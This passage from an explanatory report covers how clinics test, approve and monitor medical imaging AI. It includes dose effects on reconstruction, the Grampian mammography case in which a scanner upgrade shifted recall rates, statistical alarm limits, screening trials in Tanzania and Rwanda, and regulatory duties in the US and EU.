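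Reconstruction of this kind balances the measurement against what tissue usually looks like. For example, healthy liver usually measures 100 units, give or take 5, and a pixel in a liver lesion measures 85. The software weights the measurement and the expected value in inverse proportion to the square of their uncertainties. At the standard dose, the measurement is also uncertain by 5 units, so the two count equally. At a quarter of the dose, its uncertainty doubles to 10, and it gets only a fifth of the total weight.

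| Dose | Lesion in the final image | Contrast with healthy liver | Remaining noise | Contrast divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A quarter | 97 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The low-dose image is smoother, but its lesion has almost disappeared. The software reduced the contrast and the noise by the same factor, so the lesion is no easier to distinguish from the noise than in the unprocessed measurements. Real networks also use neighbouring pixels and can do better, but where the measurements are uncertain, they too fill in what is typical.

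Qurashi notes that AI reconstruction can also change the texture measurements that some programs use and the results of AI readers. A nodule detector trained on grainy scans may misjudge smooth ones, even when a radiologist prefers them. The simplest remedy is to have the scanner also save a conventional reconstruction and send that one to the model. Staff should set this up in advance, because scanners usually keep the raw measurements only briefly. Qurashi also recommends recording the reconstruction software version and keeping a way to return to conventional reconstruction.

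### Which method suits which fault

| Fault at the new site | Method to try first | What the site must supply | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different brightness or contrast on X-rays | Intensity normalisation | Nothing | Can hide real differences in tissue density |
| Different dyes on tissue slides | Stain normalisation, or random stain changes in training | Nothing | Leaves differences in optics and resolution |
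| Different slide scanner | A foundation model fine-tuned on matched slides | Nothing for the fine-tuning, rescanned slides for the test | Confidence may become less reliable |
| Different MRI settings | Training on varied contrast, then image translation | Unlabelled scans for translation | Smoothing or false tissue brightness |
| Features shifted by a constant amount | Re-centring with equal weight for each type of case | More than 32 unlabelled images | Usually removes only part of the loss |
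| Model relies on the scanner's signature | More balanced training data, then a site-robust training rule | Nothing | Small gains, and can erase signs of disease |
| Scores shifted but in the same order | New threshold | Patients with confirmed diagnoses | Doesn't improve the ranking |
| Readable images unlike any in training | Fine-tuning | Labelled images, with separate patients for testing | A small set can make the model worse |
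| AI reconstruction changes the model's results | Conventional reconstruction for the model | A second saved series | Noisier images at low dose |
| Blur, darkness or too low a dose has removed the evidence | A new image or another test | The patient's time | No correction of the old image can help |

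## Approving the system and watching it in use

Once a developer has chosen a correction, the clinic must check that the corrected program works on its own machines and keeps working after the next software update. Medical physicists already test hospital X-ray machines at installation and at intervals afterward. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by physicists, radiologists and regulatory scientists, proposes testing AI programs the same way.

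### Acceptance testing

*Acceptance testing* takes place between installation and the first use on patients. Mahmood and colleagues recommend that a team of clinicians, physicists, technologists and IT staff do it. The vendor supplies a reference set of images, the program's expected results and the tolerance limits. The clinic adds its own images, including enough cases from each group of patients it serves and some images with known artefacts.

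Testing the program on both the vendor's images and the clinic's helps to locate a fault. If the program misses the expected result on the vendor's images, the installation is probably wrong, for instance because the network compresses the files. If it does well on the vendor's images and badly on the clinic's, the cause is in the clinic's images, patients or labels. A silent trial shows how the program performs on all the patients who come in, before its results affect anyone's care.

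Mahmood and colleagues say that a clinic may reject a program that fails the criteria, but they leave the vendor and the clinic to set the limits. The limits below are invented examples for a program that reads retinal photographs.

| Step | Images | Who runs it | Result that stops the installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 200 from the vendor | Physicist, IT staff | Results outside the vendor's limits |
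| Local archive | 139 diseased and 139 healthy people, photographed on the clinic's cameras | Physicist, eye specialist | Sensitivity under 85% or specificity under 80% |
| Bad images | 50 that specialists call unreadable | Photographer, eye specialist | An all-clear on more than two |
| Silent trial | Every patient for four weeks | Nurses, eye specialist | More than 15% rejected on any camera |

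The clinic should write down its limits before it sees any results, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards. It should also know how often the test will give the wrong result. With 139 diseased people, a program with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail the second step by chance about 4% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about 6% of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured how many bad installations such a procedure catches, and the commentary's argument rests mainly on experience with imaging equipment. It does cite a commercial program for finding bleeding in the brain that did worse on a hospital's own scans and made some errors that nobody could explain.

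Before buying a program, a clinic can compare several on the same images. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health in London, reports that four commercial programs tested on the same Tanzanian population differed meaningfully in accuracy and practical features.

### What a regulator's clearance covers

A regulator authorises a program for a stated purpose and group of patients, and often for stated equipment. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first program to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's reading, for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA first cleared AEYE-DS, the single-photograph system, for the same desktop camera, and in 2024 for a handheld one as well. Clearances in radiology may instead list compatible manufacturers or set technical limits, such as a maximum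 slice thickness.

Clearance is weaker evidence than many buyers assume. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) cites an analysis of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Of these, 208 (29%) had been tested clinically, and only 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled as they came in.

If a clinic uses a camera that isn't on the list, the accuracy figures that supported the clearance don't apply to it. US doctors may generally use a cleared device in ways the clearance doesn't cover, but the maker may not promote that use, and the clinic has a weaker defence if a patient is harmed. It is safer to buy a listed camera or ask the vendor to add the clinic's own. A clinic that uses an unlisted camera needs to at least test its camera and a listed one on the same patients.

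### Rules on changing a program after clearance

In the US, a company normally needs a new submission if it changes a cleared program in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model or adding a camera may well have that effect. To avoid a new submission for every such change, the company can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original one. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong.

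FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final version reissued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a company with an authorised plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan can still require one. A clinic can therefore ask a vendor whether its plan includes new cameras or new thresholds, and how quickly the vendor could supply them.

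The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In the EU, software that helps diagnose disease normally needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including much medical imaging software. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

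Some of the postponed duties fall on hospitals. A hospital will have to monitor a high-risk program, report problems to the provider, and make sure that the images it feeds the program, as far as it controls them, suit the program's purpose. A hospital that substantially modifies a program can also take on the maker's legal duties. Fine-tuning on local images might count as a substantial modification, so the hospital should get advice or leave the fine-tuning to the vendor.

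None of these plans for changing the AI program covers a change to the machine that makes the images.

### The mammography upgrade

NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, screens women for breast cancer on five X-ray units, all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Researchers ran 55,916 screening examinations made there between 2016 and 2019 through Mia, a commercial AI reader from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Nobody acted on the results, because human readers had already read the examinations.

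Mia's developers had trained and tested it on several manufacturers' machines, including an older Hologic model, but not on this one. At the threshold set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service recalled 5.0%. It still ranked the examinations very well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening.

Kheiron used 16,204 of the examinations to choose a new threshold for the site. The monthly recall rates then showed a sudden rise on four of the five units, at a different date on each. The image headers showed that each rise coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth unit had no upgrade.

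| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI monthly recall rate, one threshold throughout | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| New AI threshold for each version | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The AI program did not change during the study, and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity barely changed. So the upgraded images still contained the evidence of cancer and differed only in appearance.

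With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia found 277 of 303 cancers in the examinations not used for calibration, compared with the first reader's 261. Its recall rate was 13.0%, still well above the first reader's 5.4%. The new thresholds had fixed most of the problem without retraining. But Kheiron had to ask for 35 extra cancer cases to set the second threshold, because too few women with cancer had come in since the upgrade.

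No list of approved equipment would have caught this, because the units' model name did not change. Testing the AI program on stored images would have missed it too, since those images came from the old software.

A later study of a different program found a problem similar to the one in Grampian. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography reader on 115,973 women at five English services. The program recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model, though the two groups were different women.

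Kelly and colleagues then ran the program silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds chosen on images from about 2016. After two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10% for the remaining weeks. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. They expect that new thresholds can handle moderate drift, but that a large change in how the images are made may require retraining.

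### What to track and what an alarm means

Without waiting for any diagnosis, a clinic can track the share of images the program rejects, the share of patients it flags, and the distribution of its scores. It should break each measure down by device, software version and operator, since an average over four units would have made the Scottish jumps look like a gradual rise.

A common way to set an alarm is to take the usual rate, *p*, and allow for chance in a group of *n* patients:

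limit = *p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a system usually flags 10% of patients, the upper limit for 100 patients is 19%. Even the lowest monthly recall rate after the Scottish upgrade was above that, so a unit would probably have triggered the alarm within about its first 100 women.

The average score usually gives an earlier warning than the flag rate. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 10% of them, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the average score increases the flag rate to about 16%. The flag rate would then cross its limit after about 200 patients, and the average score after about 100.

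Narrower limits catch problems sooner but waste staff time. A clinic that checks three measures on four devices every week makes 624 checks a year. It would get about two false alarms by chance with the limits above, and about 28 if it used 2 instead of 3 in the formula. Real rates also vary from week to week because the patients differ, as Kelly and colleagues found in London. Plotting the AI's flag rate beside the human readers' rate for the same patients helps, because a change in the patients should move both.

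| Alarm | Likely cause | First thing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections rise on one device | Dirty lens, failing lamp or worn detector | Clean it and photograph a test object |
| Rejections rise for one operator | Technique, haste or older patients | Compare patients' ages, then watch a session |
| Rejections fall to almost none | Someone has switched off or loosened the quality check | Feed it images known to be bad |
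| Flags jump on one device, rejections steady | New software or settings on that device | Read the headers, and stop using the program for that device |
| Flags rise everywhere, and human referrals too | More disease, or a different group of patients | Check who is attending |
| Flags fall on one device, though images look clean | New noise reduction may be hiding faint findings | Have an expert compare images from before and after |
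| Scores bunch in the middle | The program is separating ill and healthy people less well | Test it on patients with confirmed diagnoses |

Weekly counts for a single operator are small. If an operator photographs 20 people a week and has a usual rejection rate of 10%, the weekly rate would have to reach 30% to cross the limit, so monthly figures are more useful. If each nurse always uses the same camera, a high rejection rate could be due to either the nurse or the camera. Having the nurses swap cameras for a week would show which.

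None of the three measures directly shows how much disease the program misses. As a model for measuring this, Mahmood and colleagues point to US mammography, where clinics must compare their readings with biopsy results every year. They recommend a thorough yearly assessment of any AI program used for diagnosis or triage, and a new test after any change in equipment, software or patients. A clinic can also have an expert read a random sample of the cases the program cleared each month.

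Missed disease takes a long time to show up in such audits. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in one group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But their own services found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so the number of examinations needed is closer to 20,000.

### Comparing the system with present care

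A program that fails some of these tests may still be better than what patients have now. In Tanzania, people with diabetes often wait days or weeks for someone at a hospital to read their retinal photographs, and many never come back for treatment.

ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a randomised trial there, which the Lancet Global Health published in 2026. It covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Half had AI-supported screening, with the result and face-to-face counselling on the spot. The other half had the standard service, in which a health worker at a nearby hospital read the photographs and staff phoned with the result weeks later. Among people with retinopathy serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who went took an average of 10.9 days in the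 AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

The trial measured attendance, so it can't show how many people had treatment in time or kept their vision. Its entry in ISRCTN, a public register of studies, lists its aims as raising follow-up rates and assessing the AI's accuracy. If the eight weeks ran from the day of screening, people in the standard group also had less time to act on their results. Almost two-thirds of the people in the AI group who needed a specialist still didn't see one within the eight weeks.

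The trial also changed both the reader and the speed of the answer. A smaller trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating speed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that AI screened all 827 patients, and the 275 it would have referred received either immediate AI feedback or later advice after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% with immediate feedback and 39.6% without, a barely statistically significant difference. A quick human reader on site might do as well as the AI, if a clinic can find one.

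These attendance rates help show when rejected images matter. In the hypothetical clinic described earlier, the program flagged 63 of the 100 people with disease. If the clinic also referred everyone with an unreadable photograph, it referred 93 of them. The table compares that service with a perfect human reader whose results arrive late.

| Attendance rates from | Diseased people who reach a specialist: perfect reader, late result | AI, rejected patients sent home | AI, rejected patients referred |
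|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| Rwanda | 40 | 32 | 48 |

At the Tanzanian rates, even the careless version of the AI service gets more diseased people to a specialist than perfect reading does. At the Rwandan rates it gets fewer there, so whether the service does better than perfect reading depends on what the clinic does with patients whose photographs are rejected. The calculation assumes that people with an unreadable photograph attend as often as people told they have the disease, which may be too optimistic. Referring them also raises the number of referrals from 100 to 336, so it works only if the specialists have room.

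At sites where most patients already attend and get results quickly, faster results add little, and a program that rejects a fifth of its images would probably make care worse.

### Who is responsible

Mahmood and colleagues say that manufacturers, regulators, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility for the safety of an AI program. In their scheme, the vendor discloses its training data, supplies the reference images and limits, and ideally provides software to track performance. The hospital tests and monitors the program and trains its staff. The regulator reviews the evidence before sale and can require more afterwards.

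The Scottish case shows where this division can fail. One company's software changed the images, and another company's program misread them. In ordinary use, only the hospital deals with both companies, so it has to tell the AI vendor before anyone upgrades a scanner and run a short silent test afterwards.

People disagree about who should do the monitoring. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to offer the tools. Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, want independent platforms that track performance in real time, with central oversight. Vendors have an interest in keeping their programs in use, which is a reason to prefer independent monitoring, but few countries have such platforms.

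There is a similar dispute over who should set thresholds. Letting each centre set its own would be quick, but the Scottish researchers doubted that many centres had enough data or expertise, and suggested a national framework. That suits a national screening programme, but a small private clinic would more realistically depend on its vendor or join a larger hospital's monitoring.

Programs that write free text are even harder to monitor, because they have no single flag rate to plot. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after sale. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

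Whatever the regulators decide, the clinic should name one person who can switch the program off without asking the vendor, because an alarm is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. The clinic should also arrange in advance who will read the images until the program is back on.
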